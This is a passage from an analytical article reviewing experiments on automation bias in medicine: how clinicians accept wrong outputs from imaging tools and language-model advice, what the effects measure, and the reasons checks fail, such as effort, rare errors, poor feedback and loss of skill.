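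Less experienced readers reacted quite differently in an experiment on brain scans showing aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can kill or severely disable if they burst in the brain. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports how nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial tool and once without. The scans were chosen so that the tool had marked at least one false aneurysm on ten of them. Each session mixed scans with and without the tool, so a general change between sessions, the main doubt about the NHS experiment, would not have favoured either condition.

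Readers rated each artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). Three readers at each level of experience rated ten scans with false marks, giving 30 ratings per group. Without the tool, the inexperienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm at the falsely marked spot in 19 of 30 ratings. With the tool, that number fell to seven, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from nine to 21. The very experienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without the tool. For the moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, a change small enough to be chance.

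The same inexperienced readers gained the most from the tool. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although with so few patients the drop could be due to chance. Every group read faster with the tool, by about 43 seconds per scan on average.

Half the patients in this experiment had a false mark. In real use, false marks do outnumber true ones when the condition is rare. Kim and colleagues give a prevalence of 2% and, from earlier studies of such tools, a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%. Out of 1,000 patients, the tool would correctly flag about 18 and wrongly flag about 162, so nine out of ten flagged patients would not have the condition. A radiologist using it daily would get far more practice at dismissing marks than these readers did, especially since the researchers had first shown them five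 examples in which the tool was right.

Practice may not be enough to prevent unnecessary follow-up. Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. The experiment included no aneurysms that the tool had missed, but many of the readers worried little about such misses because they assumed that a commercial product must be very sensitive.

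### Right answers turned wrong

Another way to measure the effect is to record readers' answers, show them the algorithm's output, and count how many change their minds. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) did this in a 2021 online survey of 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, reported in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*. Radiographers take X-rays, and in some hospitals they also report on them. The participants judged whether X-rays of arms and hands were abnormal, first unaided, then with a heatmap, and finally with the algorithm's verdict and its stated confidence.

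The algorithm had done well on its laboratory test images, but it was right on only 12 of the experiment's 21 examinations, which came from a hospital in Australia. In one case it classified an abnormal examination as normal with 99.3% confidence.

Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points from the unaided answer to the final one when the algorithm was right, and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. The drop was 9.6 points for students and 4.3 for qualified radiographers. Students also reported changing their minds after seeing the algorithm's output more often than radiographers did, in 32.7% of cases compared with 19.3%.

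Before seeing the algorithm's advice, participants were 62.3% accurate on the examinations it would get wrong and 49.2% accurate on those it would get right, so its failures were the easier cases for people. Their accuracy then fell to 57.5% with wrong advice and rose to 62.6% with right advice. An experiment that recorded only the final answers would have found the five-point gap between those results but missed the fall and the rise, which is why experiments need to record unaided answers too.

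The heatmaps helped less than the verdicts. On abnormal examinations, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 58.5% after readers saw the heatmap, then rose to 70.3% after they saw the verdict.

All these numbers are best treated as rough, because each participant saw three examinations and more than two in five used a phone. Participants also gave their unaided answers about single images but their final answers about a whole examination with two or more images, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the other images.

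In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 small images of tissue. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with an algorithm's estimate in view. In about 7% of cases, a wrong estimate from the algorithm led an expert to change a right answer to a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other specialties, collected by Goddard and colleagues, found rates of 6% to 11%.

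Because the answers were percentages, an expert could also move part of the way towards the advice. A common measure of this, the weight of advice, is

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

The weight a pathologist gives an algorithm's advice runs from 0, which means ignoring it, to 1, which means adopting it. If the pathologist first says 40%, the algorithm says 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model built on the same idea and found that the algorithm's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own first one. This is not obviously a mistake, as they cite work suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own view, and that people usually give advice a weight of only about 0.3.

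Under time pressure, the experts relied on the algorithm more. They abandoned correct answers no more often than without it, but when they abandoned one, their final estimates were further from the truth.

### Why the estimates differ

A rate of 7% in one experiment and a third in another may describe much the same behaviour. In Milan, the 61 changed ratings were 33.9% of the readings in which the advice was wrong. Only 30% of suggestions were altered, so if the researchers split the order of presentation evenly, those 61 were about 10% of all the readings in which advice came second, within the 6% to 11% range from the older studies. A hospital needs the share of all readings to know how often its staff will be led astray, while judging how well the human check works requires the share of wrong outputs.

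Counting changes of mind has another problem when the two readings are weeks apart. People don't always judge the same image the same way twice, so some of the pathologists would have replaced a right estimate with a wrong one even without the algorithm. A control group that repeated the task unaided would show how many.

The experiments also differ in where the wrong outputs came from and how common they were.

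| Experiment | Wrong outputs | How often | Unaided reading of the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Invented by the researchers | 12 of 40 | None |
| Milan (AuntMinnieEurope) | Real suggestions shifted by one category | 30% | Yes, always first |
| Taib and colleagues | Real errors of a commercial tool | 28 of 60 | Yes, always first |
| Kim and colleagues | Real errors of a commercial tool | 10 of 20 | Yes, order balanced |
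| Rainey and colleagues | Real errors of a research model | 9 of 21 | Yes, just before the advice |

A simulated tool's errors are invented, so they can fall on any image, including one where the truth is obvious. A real tool errs on the images it handles poorly, which people may also find hard, as with the false alarms in the NHS experiment, or may find comparatively easy, as with the Australian X-rays. Results from a simulated tool therefore show that readers can be swayed but give little indication of how often a particular product will sway them.

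All five experiments contain far more algorithm errors than a reader would meet in practice. The NHS readers saw 14 unflagged cancers in a single set of 60, about four years' worth for the screening reader in the earlier example. It isn't clear which way this distorts the results. Frequent errors make people more wary, and in the radiography experiment average trust in AI fell by 0.7 on a five-point scale after three examinations. Readers in a clinic, who go months without seeing the tool fail, might check less carefully and lose more accuracy when it does. But they also have more reason to be careful, because their decisions affect real patients.

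Experience reduces the effect fairly consistently, at least for wrong marks and suggestions. In Milan the least experienced readers followed wrong advice in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%, and the pathologists with more experience relied less on the algorithm. But the groups were small, with only two very experienced readers in Milan, three in the aneurysm experiment and five in the 2023 one. The evidence that experience helps is weaker for missed cancers, where sensitivity fell to 39% among readers with a median of 14 years' experience.

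### The break-even error rate

Whether advice helps on average depends on how often it is right, as well as on how people react to it. Let e be the share of cases that the algorithm gets wrong, G the gain in the reader's accuracy when it is right, and L the loss when it is wrong. Averaged over all cases, accuracy changes by

(1 − e) × G − e × L.

This is positive when e is below the break-even error rate, G / (G + L). In the radiography figures, G is 13.4 points and L is 4.8, so the break-even rate is 13.4 / 18.2, or about 74%. For the students, G is 13.0 and L is 9.6, so the rate is about 58%.

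Taken literally, the results imply that participants would have benefited from an algorithm that was wrong on nearly three-quarters of the X-rays. This is suspicious because the question was yes or no, so anyone given such an algorithm should do the opposite of what it advises. The calculation gives this result only because correct advice influenced participants much more than wrong advice did. They may have been able to tell correct advice from wrong to some extent, but the switch from single images to whole examinations may also have inflated the gain.

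The loss is also uncertain, because Rainey and colleagues averaged accuracy over examinations. If the individual answers are pooled instead, accuracy with wrong advice fell from 148 correct out of 255 to 52 out of 92, a loss of only about 1.5 points. The break-even rate then becomes 90%, so the formula is more useful than any of these results.

The limit is much stricter for good readers. Suppose a radiologist working unaided would find 95% of the cancers that an algorithm also finds. Correct prompts can then add at most five percentage points. If the radiologist loses 32 points on the cancers that the algorithm misses, as the NHS readers did, the break-even miss rate for the algorithm is 5 / 37, or about 14%. This limit is for sensitivity alone. Current algorithms miss cancers at close to this rate. In the Swiss screening data, the algorithm missed 16 of 115 cancers, which is also about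 14%.

The gain and the loss need not stay fixed when the algorithm changes. A better algorithm earns more trust, which could raise both.

Readers still accept many wrong outputs when an algorithm's error rate is far below the break-even rate. If an algorithm is wrong on 50 of 1,000 X-rays, readers who react like the radiography participants would give about 127 more correct answers on the other 950 than they would have given unaided. Their average accuracy would improve greatly, even though they would give two or three fewer correct answers on the 50 it gets wrong.

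Yet the readers' final accuracy on those 50 cases is 57.5%, so they miss about 21 of the algorithm's errors. They would have got around 19 of those cases wrong without the algorithm as well, so using it made them only slightly worse. Because they were already unreliable on these cases, a programme that counted on them to catch the algorithm's errors would have been mistaken.

The calculation also treats every error as equally bad. If an error the advice introduces does ten times as much harm as one it prevents, the loss counts tenfold and the break-even rate falls from 74% to 13.4 / (13.4 + 48), or about 22%. The limit applies to each type of patient separately, so an algorithm could be well within it overall but far outside it for hips with Paget's disease.

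### Clinicians with AI compared with either alone

Reviews that pool many experiments mostly find that clinicians do better on average with AI. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 clinical studies and concluded that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the two rarely achieve full complementarity, in which each makes up for the other's weaknesses. An opinion article in the Hindustan Times, *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, gives figures for what appears to be the same analysis. Clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the pairs did better than either the clinician or the AI alone.

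A clinician working with an algorithm usually doesn't outperform both the clinician alone and the algorithm alone. This is what one would expect if clinicians accept some wrong outputs and reject some right ones, as the inexperienced radiologists did in 2023. If they caught the algorithm's mistakes and otherwise accepted its help, the pair would nearly always beat both. A larger analysis, covering 106 experiments in medicine and other fields, is consistent with this. According to the medical reference service epocrates, it found that pairing people with a model improved results when the people were better at the task than the model and worsened them when the model was better.

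Liu, Zhang and colleagues also found greater benefit when clinicians looked at the case and the AI output at the same time. Clinicians then have no chance to form their own opinion first, so the arrangement that works best on average may also make them most likely to be misled when the output is wrong.

The most recent pooled evidence is about language models. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians working with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone, but called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. Clinicians' documentation improved with a model's help, though about 26% to 36% of it still contained factual errors.

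Two imaging studies published in *Radiology* within a week of each other in July 2026 seemed to conflict. One was the NHS experiment. In the other, according to Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. Pesapane attributes the contrast to who was reading alongside the algorithm. A simpler explanation is the choice of cases. The NHS result that made headlines comes only from cancers the tool had missed, whereas a detection rate covers all cancers, including the many the tool gets right.

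## What clinicians do with wrong written advice, and whether automation is to blame

Errors in written advice ought to be easier to catch than a missing mark on a mammogram, because a doctor can check the advice against the patient's notes rather than search an image. In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians in Pakistan would catch such errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes their randomised trial, in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice on each case, use their ordinary references, or both. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases.

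Physicians who received advice containing errors scored 73.3% on average, and the others averaged 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. Scores also varied more in the group given planted errors, as one would expect if some answers went badly wrong and others were unaffected.

### What the 14 points measure

According to MedPath's copy of the trial's public registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, each physician named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Choosing the best top diagnosis earned 18 points, and choosing a reasonable alternative earned nine. Every other item earned at most one point. Assuming each diagnosis could earn one point for supporting findings and one for opposing findings, the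 maximum was 30, and a physician who chose a wrong top diagnosis could score at most 40%, even with full points on every other item.

The researchers first planned to weight the answers quite differently. AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), an April registration of the same trial, made the top diagnosis worth at most two points, or about two out of 23 on the same assumption. The reported averages imply that the groups differed by about 14 points on the top-diagnosis score and about seven on the rest of the answers. Under the April weights, the unadjusted gap would therefore have been about eight points instead of 11.6. The later weights are defensible, since doctors treat the diagnosis they settle on, but they make the effect look larger.

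Averaging over all six cases makes the gap between the groups look smaller. Both groups received correct advice on three of the cases, and if they did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The others could not have been misled by advice they never read, so the gap on the flawed cases may have been about 40 points among physicians who did read it.

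The physicians in this trial could choose whether to consult the advice, whereas readers in the imaging experiments generally had the output in front of them regardless. All the participants had also completed a 20-hour course on using language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically, and the registration describes the planted errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors. Such a course evidently does not solve the problem, though it may have reduced it. The trial can't show whether it did, because everyone had taken the course. The same research group has since run a trial of nudges meant to reduce automation bias.

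Like the 2023 mammography experiment with simulated suggestions, the trial did not measure how clinicians performed without advice, so the physicians given flawed advice may have done no worse than they would have alone.

### Answers before and after the advice

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found both a large benefit and a substantial risk when 46 physicians gave 736 answers, each first unaided and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Improved answers outnumbered worsened ones by nearly five to one, which works out to about 110 answers corrected and 23 made wrong.

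Those 23 answers are only 3% of the total. But when physicians who had the right answer received wrong advice, they kept their answer only 64.6% of the time, about as often as the radiologists in Milan did.

Physicians were much more likely to accept the model's advice, right or wrong, when it cited a source. They resisted 92% of wrong recommendations that had no citation, but only 35% of those that had one. They accepted 34% of correct recommendations without a citation and 77% of those with one. The comparison isn't conclusive, because recommendations with citations may have been more plausible in other ways. But it suggests that physicians were influenced by what they took to be evidence, and did not simply defer to the model.

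Medical students show the same mix of benefit and harm. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 second-year students rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot, with no mention of planted errors. The ranking improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups gave the chatbot higher ratings for influence than students whose accuracy stayed the same, so a high rating didn't show whether the chatbot had helped or harmed.

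In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 novice students and found that deliberately misleading AI explanations lowered their diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

### Residents with the findings written out

The effect of training is clearest in an experiment that used written reports instead of images. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each report came with an estimate of cancer risk, labelled as AI. Every case had two versions, one with an estimate that agreed with expert opinion and one with an estimate that was wrong, typically by about 41 percentage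 points. Each resident saw one version of each case.

The residents recommended the right management, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 84.0% of readings with a correct estimate and 67.3% with a wrong one. Nearly all of that drop came from the ten residents in their first three years.

| Residents | Right management, correct estimate | Right management, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage (10) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
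| Advanced (10) | 90.7% | 89.3% |

On the malignant cases, the early-stage residents' accuracy fell from 92% (23 of 25 readings) to 48% (12 of 25).

The early-stage residents noticed the errors to some extent. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in the estimates was 4 when the estimates were right and 3 when they were wrong. The advanced residents' confidence fell from 5 to 1. Presumably the early-stage residents suspected the wrong estimates but did not know enough to overrule them.

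Training protected against wrong advice much more here than in the imaging experiments, where even experienced readers missed more cancers when a tool left them unmarked. One likely reason is that the written reports already described the findings, so a resident who knew what they meant could see that a low risk estimate contradicted them, whereas a reader looking at a mammogram must first find the abnormality. The advanced residents' result is therefore weak evidence of how they would do with images. There was again no group without AI, so the result also can't show how much the wrong estimates hurt the junior residents compared with no estimate.

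Deliberately harmful advice may do even more damage. In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes reports that a 2026 preprint, which has not been peer-reviewed, found that 225 physicians made harmful choices in 49.4% of the decisions the harmful advice targeted, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound.

### Stopping an unsafe treatment

Intensive care physicians did considerably better in a 2023 experiment with unsafe recommendations. In a London simulation suite, 38 of them each assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient was a mannequin with a monitor and a paper chart, and an experimenter played the bedside nurse. The physicians chose doses of fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and then saw what they believed to be an AI system's recommendation. For two of the six patients, the recommendation was a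 dangerous overdose or underdose. The researchers then asked whether the physician would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Some who did not stop an unsafe recommendation asked for a senior colleague's opinion, which would probably have led to its rejection. Counting these requests as catches raises the rate to 92% and leaves about six of the 76 unsafe recommendations unquestioned.

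The experiment made errors easier to catch than in many other settings. The doses were extreme, the physicians had already committed to their own, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients. Asking directly whether to stop the recommendation also invites suspicion. But the physicians worked at a bedside with a chart and a nurse, which is closer to practice than filling in an online form.

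Such vigilance has a drawback when most recommendations are safe. Suppose that one recommendation in 100 is unsafe and physicians stop safe and unsafe ones at these rates. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about eight of the ten unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones, or roughly 35 safe ones for each unsafe one. Stopping a safe recommendation need not harm the patient, since the physician can choose another reasonable dose, but it loses whatever benefit the system was meant to provide.

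Eye-tracking glasses showed that the physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe, but they didn't look at its explanation more often or go back to the patient's data significantly more. They seem to have caught the errors by recognising that the dose itself was wrong. A dose that was wrong for a particular patient but ordinary for most would be much harder to catch that way.

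Unsafe advice may influence physicians even when they would stop it from being carried out. The physicians' own vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice.

In one of each physician's unsafe scenarios, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Thirty-six of the 38 stood firm, but the nurse persuaded the other two, both junior physicians, to let through an unsafe recommendation that they had stopped when it came from the machine alone.

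### Does it matter that the advice came from a machine?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the Qazi trial does not isolate the effect of automation, because wrong information damages reasoning whatever its source. The trial offered both groups of physicians advice from ChatGPT and varied whether that advice contained errors, so it measured the effect of the errors. The physicians might have scored just as badly if a senior colleague had written the same flawed advice.

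Wrong information can mislead clinicians without a machine. UCSF CODEX's *CODEX Digest* (2026) summarises a randomised experiment by Al Essa and colleagues, who gave medical students in the United Arab Emirates believable but distracting information about a case. When it came early, the students made more diagnostic errors and processed the case less thoroughly. Only early information shortened their processing time. Psychologists call this premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis before properly considering the alternatives.

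The most direct test of the objection compared responses to the same advice under two labels. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) sent eight chest X-ray cases to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told half of the participants that it came from an AI model called CHEST-AI and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr S. Johnson. They described both advisers as equal to experts. Each participant received correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two.

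The radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38 points. The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. The radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it just as much, so a doctor's stated scepticism about AI is poor evidence that they will catch its errors.

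This supports Zwaan and her colleagues, but it doesn't show that the harm was equal. With two wrong cases per person, each specialty gave only about 130 answers to wrong advice under each label, or 65 people's worth. A sample of that size is large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 17 points between the labels, but could easily miss a 10-point difference.

Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of wrong advice as a correct diagnosis, even if the physician's alternative was also wrong, so the experiment measured agreement with the advice more than diagnostic accuracy. Radiologists rejected wrong advice about half the time, and the other physicians did so 38% of the time.

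The researchers highlighted the 28% of radiologists who accepted both pieces of wrong advice, whom they called susceptible, and the 28% who rejected both. But if every radiologist had an even chance of rejecting each piece, about 25% would accept both and 25% would reject both by luck. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that some radiologists are especially easy to mislead.

A second experiment suggests that the label can matter. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave physicians only correct advice, again labelled as coming from AI or from a radiologist. When the X-ray had no annotation marking where to look, the AI label roughly doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis. Averaged over annotated and plain X-rays, the gain was only three to four percentage points and was not statistically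 significant within either specialty. Physicians might well also accept more wrong advice when it is labelled as AI, but the experiment did not test this.

Automation also changes more than the label on the advice. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice, and then discuss it. Software can offer an opinion on every case, unasked, before the doctor has formed one. If wrong information does the most harm when it comes early, as it did in the experiment with the students, automation could be largely to blame in a hospital even if doctors trust machines no more than they trust people. The evidence on timing is mixed, though, since the Milan radiologists followed wrong suggestions almost as often when the suggestions came second.

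What a hospital should do depends on whether automation is to blame. If physicians trust machines too much, teaching them how AI fails should help. If wrong advice misleads them equally whatever its source, that teaching addresses the wrong problem, and the hospital would do better to have doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see one from an AI or a colleague.

### An experiment that could settle it

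Separating the two explanations requires at least three randomised groups working on the same cases. One gets no advice, one gets wrong advice that it believes a person wrote, and one gets the same wrong advice attributed to a machine. Call their accuracy U, H and M. The total harm from the machine's advice then splits into two parts:

U − M = (U − H) + (H − M).

The harm from wrong machine advice has two parts, the harm that the same wrong information would do if it came from a person and the harm that automation adds. Suppose physicians are right 70% of the time without advice, 50% with wrong human advice and 45% with wrong machine advice. Of the 25 percentage points lost with machine advice, 20 would be due to the wrong information and five to automation.

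Two more groups should receive correct advice under each label, to show whether physicians accept more advice from a machine, right or wrong. Varying the timing would test whether unrequested early advice is the real problem. The researchers should also record how much of the case each physician examines, because the final answer doesn't show whether the advice replaced the physician's own search.

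| Experiment | Unaided answers | Wrong advice from AI | Same wrong advice from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Intensive-care simulation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gaube and colleagues (2021) | No | Yes, by label | Yes, by label |

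None of these experiments has all three groups, so how much automation adds is still unknown. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between human and machine advice would need about 1,560 answers to wrong advice under each label, even if every answer were independent. If each physician saw three cases with wrong advice, that would require about 520 physicians in each group, compared with 22 in the Qazi trial.

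## Why wrong output gets past the person checking it

A clinician who lets a wrong output through may not have checked it, may have checked it and seen nothing wrong, or may have doubted it but accepted it anyway. Researchers have proposed causes for all three, but the evidence is uneven, and much of the clearest evidence comes from studies that used students, laboratory tasks or invented diseases.

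### The effort of checking

People may check less when checking is harder. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed experiments in which people used an automated aid but could have done the task and checked the aid's output themselves. Researchers outside medicine mostly believed that automation bias arose only when people did several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera also found it in single tasks, typically diagnostic ones with output that was complicated to verify.

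The experienced NHS readers coped with false marks but missed many unmarked cancers, possibly because checking a mark means looking at one spot, while checking an unmarked image means searching all of it.

The review offers fairly weak support, though. Only 40 of 890 papers qualified, six of them from health care, and few tested the bias against a control condition. Tasks that are hard to check also tend to be hard to do, so comparing different tasks can't separate the effects of these two difficulties.

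For *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues had 120 Australian medical students prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list had three medicines in simple cases and eight in complex ones, and one of them was unsafe for that patient. In three cases the prescribing system gave no alerts, and in three its alerts were correct. In the other three it failed to flag the unsafe medicine and raised a false alert about a safe one. The students could open a standard drug reference with one click, and the researchers had told them always to double-check alerts against it.

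| Alerts | Missed unsafe medicine, simple case | Missed unsafe medicine, complex case | Withheld safe medicine, simple case | Withheld safe medicine, complex case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 48.3% | 3.3% | 12.5% |
| Correct | 7.5% | 9.2% | 4.2% | 10.0% |
| Wrong | 79.2% | 75.0% | 69.2% | 64.2% |

Wrong alerts did a great deal of harm, but no more in complex cases than in simple ones. If harder checking made the bias worse, the gap between the first and last rows should have been wider in the cases with eight medicines. For missed medicines, it was slightly narrower, at 27 percentage points instead of 33. Interrupting the students made no significant difference either.

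Other experiments do support the idea. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, cite work in which people depended more on AI when a problem had more variables. Perhaps the extra medicines made the students' checking take longer without making any single check harder.

The system also logged when students opened the drug reference. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) reports that students who consulted it spent 34% of their time there without alerts, 18.2% with correct alerts and 26.6% with wrong ones. Students who spent less time there made more errors, so the alerts replaced some of their own checking.

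But checking often failed too. With wrong alerts, 46% of students missed the unsafe medicine despite opening the page that would have revealed the problem, and 35% did so with no alerts. Making the check quicker and easier would not have helped them, since they had already done it. Overload does not seem to be the reason either, because an earlier analysis of the same experiment found that students who missed the unsafe medicine had a lower mental load than those who caught it. This conflicts with the usual view, repeated in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, that automation bias goes with higher mental load.

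### Rare errors

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) found that people monitoring an automated system were worse at noticing a single failure when they had other tasks to do at the same time. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* later similarly reported that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

In separate laboratory research led by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, people searching images for target objects missed a larger share of them when the objects were rare than when they were common. Evans and colleagues found the same effect in breast screening, where radiologists missed more of the same cancers when the cases were scattered through their routine work than when they were in a test set containing many cancers.

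A more reliable algorithm makes its own errors rarer, and a reader may then become less likely to notice those that remain. This could happen even to a reader who reasons perfectly. Suppose the reader recalls any woman whose chance of cancer is at least 5%. How strong a finding on the image must be to justify a recall depends on how common cancer is in the group:

strength needed = (0.05 / 0.95) ÷ (women with cancer / women without).

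Strength here means how many times as often the finding appears in women with cancer as in women without it. Among the 10,000 women in the MASAI example, 68 have cancer, so the strength needed is about 8. If an algorithm flags 90% of the cancers and 10% of the healthy women, about seven cancers remain among some 8,900 unflagged women, and the strength needed rises to about 69. If it flags 95% of the cancers instead, the strength needed is about 138.

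The reader would therefore be right to dismiss some densities on an unflagged mammogram that would have justified a recall without the algorithm, and more of them with the better algorithm. The calculation treats the algorithm's output and the reader's impression as independent evidence, which they seldom are, but the direction of the effect is clear enough.

The rarity of missed cancers also makes a careful search less rewarding. In the NHS experiment, readers spent a median of 25 seconds on each mammogram without prompts. At that rate, a reader would spend about nine hours on unflagged examinations for every cancer the first algorithm missed, and about 18 hours for every cancer the better algorithm missed. Few people can search hard for that long when they find almost nothing, so some of the lost detection probably comes from inattention.

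This does not necessarily make patients worse off. If the reader catches half of the seven cancers that the first algorithm misses, three or four get through. The better algorithm misses only three or four, so the outcome is about the same even if the reader catches none. But the reader's check is weaker, and a programme might still be relying on it if the algorithm suddenly got worse, for example after a software upgrade on the X-ray machines.

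Evans and colleagues showed that clinicians looking for disease miss more of it when it is rare. It is mostly an inference that they also miss more of an algorithm's errors when those are rare. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* presents the link between reliability and missed errors as a general point about people using imperfect decision support. The mammography and aneurysm experiments each used a single, high error rate, so they can't show what happens when errors become rarer.

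To test properly whether readers miss more errors when errors are rare, an experiment would give two groups the same ten wrong outputs, mixed with 50 correct ones for one group and 5,000 for the other. Each reader in the second group would need about 35 hours, which may be why such experiments are hard to find.

### Outcomes that fail to correct the belief

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians learn from experience when an algorithm is unreliable, in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. A label, supposedly from an AI system, described half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as "lowly sensitive". The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

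The patients' labels had no bearing on whether they recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered either way, so the drug did nothing. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The researchers took the correct rating to be the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

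| Drug and label | Patients given the drug | Mean rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, high sensitivity | 89.3% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, low sensitivity | 55.7% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, high sensitivity | 78.3% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, low sensitivity | 36.8% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' own treatment choices helped hide the error. In the first experiment they treated more of the supposedly sensitive patients, so about 65% of those patients recovered, compared with about 48% of the others. A physician who kept a rough mental tally would have seen a real difference in recovery between the two groups and could easily have attributed it to the patients themselves. To see that the labels meant nothing, the physician would have had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

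Even that comparison would not have settled the matter, because a typical physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With numbers that small, the difference between the two groups' recovery rates is uncertain by about 28 percentage points either way, and the physicians' ratings differed by only 18.5 points. Keeping some faith in the labels was therefore more reasonable than Vinas and colleagues suggest when they write that physicians struggled to learn from the evidence. They do acknowledge that deferring to a classification may be sensible for a doctor who knows nothing about the disease.

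Believing that the useless drug worked is harder to defend. The typical physician gave it to about 35 patients and withheld it from 25. That was enough to make a benefit of more than about 25 points unlikely, yet the average ratings were 68 and 47. Some physicians may have misunderstood the question, since both ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the recovery rate among patients who got the drug.

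The experiments don't show that physicians trust AI in particular, because no group saw the same labels without the AI description. The team found the same pattern in earlier experiments with members of the public, which did not present the labels as AI-based. In the first physician experiment, participants' attitudes to AI made no significant difference to how closely they followed the labels, so a questionnaire about trust would not have identified those most at risk.

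Clinicians in practice usually get much poorer feedback. A reader who misses a cancer that the algorithm did not flag may hear about it a year later, if at all, and by then will have read thousands of other examinations. When feedback does arrive, a busy reader may not use it. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* describes an experiment in which people classified vessels. The paper suggests that operators with a high workload may stop tracking how well an aid performs and rely on their earlier judgement of it, but the experiment did not test this.

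### Loss of skill

When an algorithm misses an abnormality, the clinician has to find it without help, and regular use of the algorithm might weaken that ability. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, some in the three months before the centres introduced detection software and the rest in the three months after.

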